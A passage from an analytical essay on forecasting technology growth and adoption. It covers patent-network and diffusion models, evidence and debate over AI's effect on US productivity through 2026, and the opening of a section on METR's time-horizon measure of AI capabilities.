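Forecasting technologies as a cluster and forecasting them separately are the two extremes of this formula. If similar technologies had all grown at exactly the same rate, τ would be zero and the forecaster should ignore the new technology's own record. The forecaster should ignore the group instead if τ were huge because the growth rates had almost nothing in common. Part of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about the size of τ, which forecasters can measure if they have enough earlier cases. A single case, such as the electric motor, is not enough because τ measures the spread between cases.

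### Patents in linked fields

Patents are a good source of evidence that related technologies help predict one another, because each patent cites earlier patents that it builds on. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) analysed 1.8 million US patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field drew on every other field. They then predicted how many patents each field would produce in each year from 1995 to 2004, based on the amount of patenting over the previous ten years in the fields it drew on.

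Coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar numbers of patents in 1975–84. Coatings drew heavily on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies, while nuclear and X-ray technology drew on electrical measurement and testing, which grew much less than the chemical group in the following decade. After 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

Across 36 broad fields, these calculations explained 55% of the variation in the number of patents, though much of this may only reflect that large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked at changes within each field instead, the calculations explained 14%. A field whose expected patenting rose by 10% had about 8.5% more patents, or 3–4% more when they used several hundred narrower fields.

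The result held when they dropped any one of the broad fields, but it depended on keeping at least some of the fields in computing and communication, the area where Albright found that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best. It is also not quite a forecast, because the calculation for 2004 uses patents up to 2003, and the effects were estimated from the same years they are used to explain.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, ran a hindcast using a model in which a field grows faster if its own research effort grows faster or if the fields it cites do. In their example, the research efforts of two technologies grow by 2% and 5% a year. The technologies grow at those same rates in isolation, but at 2.75% and 4.25% if each draws half its knowledge from the other. The links bring their growth rates closer together, much as partial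 pooling does with estimates.

They fitted the model to patents from 1947 to 2002 in about 650 fields and forecast the number of patents in each year from 2003 to 2017. For comparison, they also forecast each field separately from its own past. The gain in the table is the separate forecast's percentage error minus the network forecast's, so errors of 70% and 50% give a gain of 20 percentage points.

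| | Neighbours' later growth known | Only data up to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields where the network forecast did better | 86% | 63% |
| Significantly better | 69% | 41% |
| Significantly worse | 6% | 18% |

Only the right-hand column shows what someone could have achieved in 2002. The average gain is large, but using the network made the forecast significantly worse in almost one field in five. A few fields may also account for much of the average, because a forecast can be too high by far more than 100% but can't be too low by more than 100%. Pichler and colleagues note that they used the latest classification of patents, which leaves out how new fields emerge. A forecaster in 2002 would not have known which fields the patent office would later recognise.

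### How long countries take to adopt

A field can produce many patents for things that few people use, so adoption has to be measured separately. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred arrival dates from the curve of use over time. Use typically grows fastest just after a technology arrives, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent arrival. They estimated that steam and motor merchant ships arrived in the United States in about 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

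The average adoption lag was 45 years. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put the average at 47, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the average alone is a poor forecast for any particular case. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries 18%. The overlap between the two explained another 11%, leaving 17% unexplained. These estimates leave out about a third of the cases, mostly because the method estimated that the technology arrived more than ten years before it was invented.

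Forecasters can borrow information about countries more easily than information about the technology itself. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so a country that was late with telephones will probably be late with the next technology too. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds that, for 25 technologies in 139 countries, one curve per technology fits well once it is shifted sideways for late arrival and up or down for how intensively people use the technology. But the largest source of variation is the technology itself, and forecasters don't yet know its effect when the technology is new.

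A technology's date of invention gives some idea of how long it will take to reach countries. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years on average to do so, and that this acceleration began long before computers. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and also found that lags had shortened. The table compares the average lags for some of these technologies with the lags their trend implies from the invention date alone.

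| Technology | Date of invention used | Lag implied by trend | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1885 | 38 years | 39 years |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 18 years | 14 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 18 years | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 14 years | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 years | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 10 years | 2 years |

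Electric cars had about the same lag as the original cars, and a much longer one than personal computers, which have the same invention date. Solar power's lag was also close to electricity's, which was 49 years. In both cases, a technology's purpose was a better guide to its lag than its era, which is some evidence against theories that group technologies by era. However, these are only two cases, and I chose them after seeing the results.

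The lags also depend heavily on when the counting starts. Fink and colleagues start with Bell Labs' silicon cell for solar power and a General Motors prototype for electric cars, but with the commercial launch in Norway for 4G. The shortest lags are also short partly because the data end in 2023. No country can yet have a 4G lag of more than 14 years, and a country that gets its first network in 2030 will raise the average. For 4G, they also count people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

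Forecasters may be able to borrow only limited information from one general purpose technology to another. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that these technologies are alike mainly in being costly to adopt, because users must invent new ways of working. Large firms and firms in big cities find this easier. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records with few local specialists to call on still had substantially higher costs six years later.

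The benefits, however, differ between technologies. Agrawal and colleagues return to data on internet use at 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Those in large cities were more likely to have adopted demanding applications, such as software for managing a company's operations. But they were somewhat less likely to have adopted email and web browsing, which needed little expertise and were most useful to remote businesses. A forecaster who expected every general purpose technology to spread first where experts are plentiful would have predicted the pattern correctly for the software but not for email.

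### Forecasting a product before anyone has bought it

Companies have to plan factories and advertising for products that have no sales yet, so marketing researchers have tested borrowed forecasts more directly than economists have. They mostly use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969:

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

Here Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far and m is the number who eventually will. The first term covers innovators, who buy without waiting for anyone else, and the second covers imitators, who buy because others have. If p is zero, this is the logistic curve with q as its growth rate. Forecasters usually take p and q from earlier products and estimate m separately, such as by surveying consumers.

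Small differences in these numbers can shift the peak in new purchases by years. The peak comes after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, so with p = 0.01, it comes after nine years if q = 0.4 and after about six if q = 0.66.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested this approach on American consumer electronics. They estimated p and q for 23 products launched before 1995, using only sales data up to that year, and used these values to forecast the sales of 21 later products, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. The errors below are percentages of each product's average yearly sales.

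| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 103% and 69% |
| One earlier product, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar earlier product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53% |
| Best single product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| Curve fitted to the new product's actual sales | 14% |

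Even the best practical methods missed by about half of average sales. A real forecaster would probably have done worse, because Goodwin and colleagues took m from the new products' later sales, assuming that a company could estimate it accurately. They also didn't test a simple baseline that used no earlier products, so the results show which analogies work best but not how much analogies improve forecasts.

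Averaging several products helped, but there was little to gain beyond five or six. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If products vary independently around a common average with spread τ, the error from using the average of n earlier products to predict a new one has the variance

τ² (1 + 1/n)

Using five earlier products instead of one cuts the typical error by 23%, but increasing the number from five to 23 cuts it by only another 7%. Averaging removes the peculiarities of the earlier products but not those of the new one.

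Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random, even though the researchers compared products on 13 characteristics, including price, portability and launch date. For DVD players, using the most similar product gave an error of 113%, compared with 27% for the average of all 23 products. For smartphones, using the three most similar products gave an error of 29%, compared with 60% for the average of all 23. Nobody could have known before the launches which method would work better for each product.

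Changes in the market also made the analogies misleading. Imitation was stronger for the newer products, perhaps because the internet spread recommendations faster or because prices fell more quickly. One method, which predicted q from a product's characteristics, underestimated it by 0.26 on average, the same difference as in the example above. Averaging more old products would not correct this error, because they all share it.

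### When the product has a few years of sales

Borrowing works better once a product has some sales of its own. *Investigating New Product Diffusion across Products and Countries* (Sudhir, Ainslie and Talukdar, 2001) used a hierarchical Bass model, which estimates m, p and q for each product in each country and uses partial pooling to pull those estimates towards the ones for other products and countries. This improved forecasts substantially, most of all in a product's first years in a new country, as one would expect from the formula. Data on other products in the same country were more useful for estimating how many people would eventually buy, while data on the same product in other countries were more useful for estimating how quickly they would.

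Sood, James and Tellis (2007), in *Functional Data Analysis*, ran a larger trial with 760 adoption curves from 21 products and 70 countries. They used each method to forecast the next five years of a curve from its first five or ten, along with the timing and height of the peak. Their best method described each curve by its overall level and by whether its growth came early or late, then used the other curves to estimate what usually happened next. It also accounted for the product each curve belonged to.

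This method beat a Bass curve fitted separately to each case on every measure except next-year growth when ten years of data were available, which is where a product's own record should be most useful. The separate curves did badly when sales had been flat for years and then took off, because two years of rapid growth made their forecasts far too high.

The trial was easier than real forecasting. Sood and colleagues chose the test curves at random instead of by date, so a forecast for DVD players in one country could draw on what happened to DVD players elsewhere in the same years. They also left out products whose growth had not yet peaked.

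### Choosing the group

Partial pooling determines how much weight the group gets, but the forecaster still has to choose the group. In the example at the start, the similar technologies grew by 20% a year. Suppose another forecaster uses the same formula and the same data on the technology itself, but chooses a group that grew by 50% a year, with the same spread. The estimated growth rate rises from 24% to 48% a year, which implies 50-fold growth over ten years instead of about ninefold.

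When Bass and his colleagues were forecasting subscriptions to satellite television in the 1990s, they asked managers whether subscriptions would follow the pattern of colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers chose cable. The forecasts looked promising, but Goodwin and colleagues point out that the test had only five observations. They also warn that people tend to choose analogies that are recent, easy to remember or only superficially similar.

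Standard product categories may not help either. Goodwin and colleagues examined published values of p and q for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the record, they found no significant difference between the groups. A forecaster would therefore have learned little about how a product would spread from knowing that it was consumer electronics, even though that category is much narrower than a wave or a revolution.

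A broad group has the advantage of more members, and the formula gives them less weight if they differ widely. A narrow group may be more relevant, but with three or four members, any estimate of its spread is largely a guess. If those few happen to have grown at similar rates, the forecaster will trust the group far too much.

Failed technologies are often missing from the group. SAS's *Forecasting new products (Part 3)* (2014), a software company's blog post, notes that people dislike forecasting that their own product will fail, so they tend to ignore similar products that did. Researchers also leave out failures, but for better reasons. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Goodwin and colleagues dropped earlier products whose sales didn't fit a sensible Bass curve, and Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies whose costs had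 not clearly fallen.

Suppose the group that averaged 20% growth contains only survivors, and that for every two of them a third technology failed and shrank by 10% a year, with the same spread around that average. The whole group then averages only 10%:

| | Survivors only | Failures included |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 20% | 10% |
| Spread | 10 points | 17 points |
| Forecast before launch | 20% | 10% |
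| Forecast once its own record shows 40%, with a standard error of 20 points | 24% | 23% |
| Margin of error on that later forecast | 9 points | 13 points |

Leaving failed technologies out of the group doubles the forecast made before launch. Once the new technology has some record of its own, leaving them out hardly changes the estimate, because including them also increases the group's spread and so reduces the weight given to the group. But a forecaster who leaves them out is still too confident.

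A forecaster can test a group of related technologies before relying on it by leaving out each member in turn and predicting it from the others, using only data from before that member's launch. If those predictions are no better than ones from a much broader group, the narrower group adds nothing. The test requires a membership rule that someone could have applied at the time, and it must include technologies that met the rule and then disappeared.

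## Forecasts of AI adoption and productivity

Forecasters have only a few years of data on AI's economic effects, so they badly need evidence from other technologies. Some economists draw on earlier general purpose technologies and expect a long delay followed by a boom. Others set history aside and add up how much AI could save on each task people are now paid to do.

### The forecast of 2017

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the best-known forecast based on history in September 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They wanted to explain why technologists were so excited about AI when American labour productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year since 2005. They considered three possible explanations: the excitement was mistaken, official statistics were missing the gains, or a few companies were capturing the gains and wasting much of them by fighting over them. They preferred a fourth, that firms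 had not yet had time to reorganise. They classed AI as a general purpose technology and expected it to raise productivity after a lag.

Much of their evidence for the lag came from computers, where firms' gains from investment peaked after about seven years. Online shopping took longer to matter. Many people in the late 1990s expected it to transform retailing, but it made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10% in 2017.

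They also showed that slow growth in one decade is poor evidence of slow growth in the next. Using American data since 1948, they estimated that

next decade's growth = 1.95% + 0.086 × last decade's growth

Past growth explained less than 1% of the variation. The formula, which ignores AI, gives about 2.1% a year for the next decade after a decade of 1.3% growth. Figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) imply that output per hour in American business grew by 2.1% a year from 2017 to 2025. The close match is partly luck, but it gives forecasts of an AI boom a strong baseline to beat. The Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast from 1.8% to 1.5% in 2017, which so far looks like the wrong direction.

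Brynjolfsson and colleagues supported their optimism with simple arithmetic. The United States had 3.5 million professional drivers among 122 million private-sector workers. If driverless vehicles reduced the number of drivers to 1.5 million, 120 million people could produce what 122 million had produced, and productivity would be 1.7% higher. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.17 percentage points a year. AI that replaced 60% of the 2.2 million people in call centres would add another 1% in total. They didn't say which ten years they meant, but the decade after 2017 was much too early for the fall in driver numbers, since driverless cars were still rare in 2026.

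The forecast as a whole didn't say when productivity growth would pick up or by how much, either. They wrote that the optimists would be wrong if productivity growth "never escapes its current doldrums", but they set no deadline for this.

### The productivity J-curve

The same three economists later developed their explanation of the lag into the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first causes statistics to understate productivity and later causes them to overstate it. Syverson explains why in his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. If a company pays employees to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays them to redesign the company around AI, statisticians count their hours but usually not the new way of working they create, which may be just as valuable as a building.

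Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Each can make one unit of goods a year or do one unit of reorganisation, which raises the output of goods by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Goods (measured output) | Measured growth | Goods plus reorganisation | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | −10.0% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 92 | 2.2% | 102 | 2.0% |
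| 3 | 10 | 94 | 2.2% | 104 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 101 | 7.4% | 106 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 107 | 5.9% | 107 | 0.9% |

The number of workers stays the same, so output and labour productivity grow at the same rate. Measured productivity drops when the reorganisation starts, then grows at about the true rate while it continues. It surges in years 4 and 5, as the reorganisation winds down, mostly because people go back to making things that statisticians count.

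Total factor productivity is also misleading at the end. The seven extra units of goods in year 5 are the return on 35 units of earlier work. Nobody recorded that work as capital, so the extra goods appear in the statistics as technical progress.

Real reorganisations are slower. Syverson reports that for other technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, and the accumulated error could exceed 10% of measured productivity. He concludes that AI could be having an effect even if growth stayed slow.

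### Adding up the tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast AI's effects by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on each. He did not use earlier technologies as a guide.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with, weighted by wages | 20% | Ratings of what language models could do in 2023 |
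| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | Two experiments, on writing and customer service |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% | National data |

Multiplying 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 gives about 0.0066, so total factor productivity would be 0.66% higher after ten years, an increase of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high because the experiments had used easy tasks, so he lowered it to 0.53%.

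In the 2017 paper, using AI in driving and call centres would together raise labour productivity by about 2.7%. With Acemoglu's labour share, that is about 1.4% in total factor productivity, twice the gain he estimates for the whole economy. The optimists and the pessimist therefore disagree about what AI can do in particular jobs as well as about history.

Several of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI has improved. The experiments behind the 27% saving tested chatbots that answered one request at a time, whereas programmers can now hand an entire job to an AI agent. The 23% was based on vision systems that a company often had to adapt for each use, which costs far more than subscribing to a general model. He also left out any effect of AI on scientific research. If AI could help with 40% of tasks, half of those were worth automating and the saving was 50%, the gain would be 5.4%,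 eight times his estimate.

Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* argues that when mistakes are costly and hard to spot, output is limited by how much people can verify. Suppose a legal report takes eight hours to write and two to check. If AI writes it instantly but a lawyer needs five hours to check the result, the total time falls only by half, from ten hours to five.

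Acemoglu's method at least lets a reader change any input and see how the result changes. But his result will be nearly impossible to check against national statistics. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, a change three times the size of the yearly effect he forecast.

### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson eventually bet Robert Gordon, who thought computers could not match electricity, that American productivity would grow quickly in the 2020s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter post by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners, quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace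 (2025) that the bet was more about reputation.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The latest official release, from 5 November 2026, puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If revisions don't change that figure, growth needs to average only about 1.0% a year over the remaining three and a quarter years for him to win. Gordon would narrowly lose even if productivity grew at his long-run forecast of 1.2% a year from now on. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus at one point gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance (Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*), which looks low given the November figures.

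The baseline determines how impressive a win for Brynjolfsson would be. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so reaching 1.8% would take an increase of more than 60%. Syverson now puts the 2010s average at about 1.5%, which would make the increase only 20%. Someone who used the average since 1947, 2.1% a year, would have taken Brynjolfsson's side without knowing anything about AI. The bet is a good test of Gordon's pessimism, but Brynjolfsson could win it for reasons unrelated to AI.

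### The claim that the payoff has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson went further and wrote in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off was "finally visible". Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that official figures for US job gains in 2025 had just been revised from 584,000 down to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. In his view, companies were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". He cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

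Later data have been less dramatic. By August the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.1%. Growth then slowed to an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, before rising to 2.1% in the second and 3.6% in the third. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, the same as the average since 1947.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* suggests that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, may be driving economic growth. This is a weaker objection to Brynjolfsson's claim about productivity than it would be to a claim about GDP, because building data centres adds hours of work as well as output. The Decoder also notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, which is a reason to check his evidence carefully but not to reject it.

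Timing is a bigger problem. The faster growth that Syverson describes, about 2.2% a year, began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. People also began changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased, around the time growth picked up. Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause, but it may be contributing now.

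Daniel Rock, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, thinks the AI now visible in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. If the lag is about seven years, as it was for computers, investments made in 2015 would show up around 2022, so his explanation fits the dates well. But Rock suggested it after the acceleration, and a forecaster who can choose which kind of AI to count can fit many other dates too.

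If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson plotted how much more each sector contributed to productivity growth in 2019–25 than in 2007–19 against its use of AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing weakened it considerably, because its productivity accelerated strongly although few retailers used AI. Without retailing the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson acknowledges that it is hard to defend excluding the sector that fits the pattern worst. Much of the 2019–25 period also came before generative AI, so even a strong correlation could reflect other advantages of the industries that later adopted it.

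*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the most detailed case against an AI productivity boom. It argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the surplus shrink, which raised output per hour without any new technology. Growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted that slowdown or which industries' productivity accelerated. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

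This evidence makes it hard to credit AI with most of the acceleration up to 2024, when the industry data end. Surplus workers are a less convincing explanation over the longer period. Keeping too many workers lowers productivity at first, and letting them go restores it, so the two effects should cancel out between late 2019 and 2026. Yet productivity grew 2.2% a year over that period, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Something else, possibly AI, must have raised the average.

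The explanation matters for government budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included a boost from AI in its economic forecast for the first time. CSIS calculates that the government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the faster growth turns out to be temporary.

### Any use, daily use and profit

People took up generative AI faster than they took up the internet or personal computers. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that nearly 40% had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. About 20% used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first in 1981. The difference was much smaller at work, where 28% of employed people used generative AI after two years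 and 25% used personal computers after three.

These comparisons depend on the starting dates. Hobbyists were buying personal computers in the 1970s, so counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. The comparisons also count someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question the same as someone who spent a month's wages on a computer. The number of users is therefore a weaker measure of economic importance for AI than it was for computers.

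Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), compare a Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of American firms used AI with a McKinsey survey in which 88% did. The Census Bureau samples 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, while large companies dominate McKinsey's sample. Both figures can be right if large companies are much more likely than small ones to use AI.

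The table adds newer figures from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | 17%, March 2026 | About 25%, late 2026 |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 50%, late 2025 | 53%, third quarter of 2026 |
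| US employees using AI at work daily (Gallup) | 13%, late 2025 | 16%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | About the same | 37%, 2026 |

Only three in ten employees who use AI at work use it every day, and fewer than half of the companies that use it report any effect on profit. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a survey with a bleaker result. Profit is an imperfect measure, though, because competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

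Two simple baselines for daily use will be easy to check later. Half of American employees will use AI daily in about 2035 if daily use keeps rising by three percentage points every three quarters, or in about 2031 if it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Both baselines rely on rounded figures less than a year apart, and the real ceiling may be far below 100%, since many jobs involve little work that AI can do.

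### Time savings and employment

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In the 2025 version of their paper, now called *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

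Other estimates of the time saved are much higher. Fortune (2026) cites a London School of Economics study in which employees in some professions potentially saved a whole working day each week. A rough calculation shows what the two estimates would mean for the American economy:

- If the 53% of employees who use AI at all saved 3% of their time, the total saving would be 1.6% of hours.
- If only the 16% who use it daily saved anything, but each saved a fifth of their time, the total would be 3.2%.

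If people turned every hour they saved into extra output, this would come to between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared. That is about the size of the acceleration Syverson describes, but the Danish results show little sign that people do this, and most of the AI use came after the acceleration had started.

Syverson reads the early studies as showing that AI has so far had remarkably little effect on the number of jobs in either direction. American layoffs were steady in September 2026, when employers had 7.5 million unfilled jobs. Syverson also explains that higher productivity need not reduce employment by the same proportion, because it lowers costs and prices, so people buy more, and someone has to produce the extra goods. The economy absorbed past booms that added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to growth for a decade or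 two, but he thinks it might struggle if AI raised productivity by 5 to 10% a year.

The clearest warning signs concern particular groups of workers. Baily and colleagues cite research in which demand for programmers grew noticeably more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson found in 2025 that, in exposed occupations, AI was hurting workers aged 22 to 25 the most, and The Decoder puts the drop in new hires at roughly 16%. But technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so some of this would probably have happened without AI. Losses among young programmers could be real without showing up in national totals, and they would be weak evidence about total employment.

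### A technology that speeds up research

Baily and colleagues give a further reason to expect large gains. They argue that generative AI is probably both a general purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research more efficient, as the microscope did. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it, but more efficient research could produce a continuing stream of innovations.

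Suppose one technology raises productivity by 5% over ten years and then has no further effect, while another makes research more efficient and raises yearly productivity growth from 2.0% to 2.2%. After ten years the second technology has raised productivity by only 2%. It catches up after 25 years and then stays ahead, so a forecaster who compared only the first decade would misjudge which technology has the larger long-run effect.

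The higher growth might not last, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that the same amount of research effort has been producing less progress in many fields. If discoveries keep getting harder, a single improvement in research methods uses up the easier ones sooner, and growth gradually returns to its earlier rate unless AI keeps improving.

Baily and colleagues think AI will raise productivity. They report that a $349 graphics processor did 0.3 trillion calculations per second in 2007, while a $299 one did 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a calculation fell by a factor of nearly 60. They also say AI can help researchers by cleaning up imperfect observations, analysing data, simulating experiments that would otherwise need a laboratory, and handling the writing. Scientists and programmers account for a much larger share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude than of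 jobs.

Their evidence that AI has already sped up research is thinner. The number of AI-related patents rose by half but has been roughly flat since 2019, before generative AI became popular. Patents on AI also don't show that AI helps people invent other things. Each quarter, about 60 public companies mention AI close to words such as "research", which shows interest more than results.

They expect a "noteworthy increase" in labour productivity but decline to say how large or when. Even a big contribution might be hard to see. They warn that earlier information technology, including machine learning, is already part of recent productivity growth and that its effect may be fading, so generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could make growth any faster.

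### What would count against the J-curve

Supporters of the J-curve could explain slow productivity growth by saying that companies were still investing, and when growth sped up, Brynjolfsson said that the returns on that investment had begun to arrive. If a theory makes slow and fast growth equally likely in any given year, neither can be evidence for it. National productivity figures alone therefore can't test the J-curve unless someone says in advance how long the dip will last.

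The mechanism behind it can be tested because it depends on the amount of unrecorded work. In the example with 100 workers, measured growth surged only when people stopped reorganising. Annual company surveys could measure how many hours employees spend on training and on redesigning their work around AI. If measured productivity surged while those hours were still rising quickly, a harvest from earlier unrecorded work would not explain the surge.

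That is a problem for the February claim. The share of American businesses using AI rose by about half between March and late 2026, so many firms were only starting to reorganise, which should have been holding measured growth down. Brynjolfsson could reply that large companies started years earlier and account for much of the country's output. Settling this would require data from individual firms, and the early adopters should show both the dip and the recovery first. If firms that began in 2018 had done no better by 2028 than similar firms that waited, the J-curve would not have held for AI.

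Because surveys of unrecorded investment are scarce, economists have often estimated it from share prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study in which each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about ten dollars of a firm's market value, and they take this as a sign of large hidden investments in reorganisation. But in a bubble, economists using this method would count investors' enthusiasm as investment, and the J-curve would then lead them to expect a large future payoff from reorganisation that firms had not carried out.

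## Forecasts of AI capabilities

The J-curve describes the delay between adopting AI and benefiting from it. AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, usually concern an earlier date, such as when a system can first do all the work of a human researcher. Such a system could exist for years before most firms used it.

Few people have tried to forecast AI's abilities from earlier technologies, and the forecasts that can now be checked did poorly. Goldstein's long-wave theory implied that about 2001 to 2030 would be a poor period for any new technology, and Robert Pry listed AI as dominating the economy only after 2050. Tom Davidson, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He estimated about an 8% chance that AI would match people at any mental work by 2036, based on how often researchers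 had reached similarly ambitious goals in the past.

In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra instead extrapolated trends in AI itself: the price of computing, companies' spending on training, and the amount of computing needed to get a given result. By 2022 she put the chance of developing AI that would transform the economy by 2036 at 35%. Neither forecast is due yet, but the choice of method clearly affected the results a lot.

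### How long a task can AI complete?

Since 2025 the most influential trend has been the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long chains of actions than with any single step. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, goes roughly like this:

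1. Pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and average the times of those who succeed.
2. Have an AI agent try each task six times.
3. Fit a curve to the agent's chance of success as the tasks get longer for people.
4. Find the task length at which that chance is 50%. This is the agent's time horizon.
5. Do the same for newer models and measure how fast the horizon grows.

The curve in the third step is

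P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off. If β is 1, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h and 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, at 320 minutes. This 5.33-fold increase amounts to 2.42 doublings (log₂ 5.33), or one about every 113 days. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would allow a doubling time of anywhere from 76 to 182 days.

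Using more models narrows that range, but the forecaster must then choose where to start the trend. METR's doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The table extends each trend from Opus 4.5 to 20 November 2026, when METR released its next major update.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
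|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
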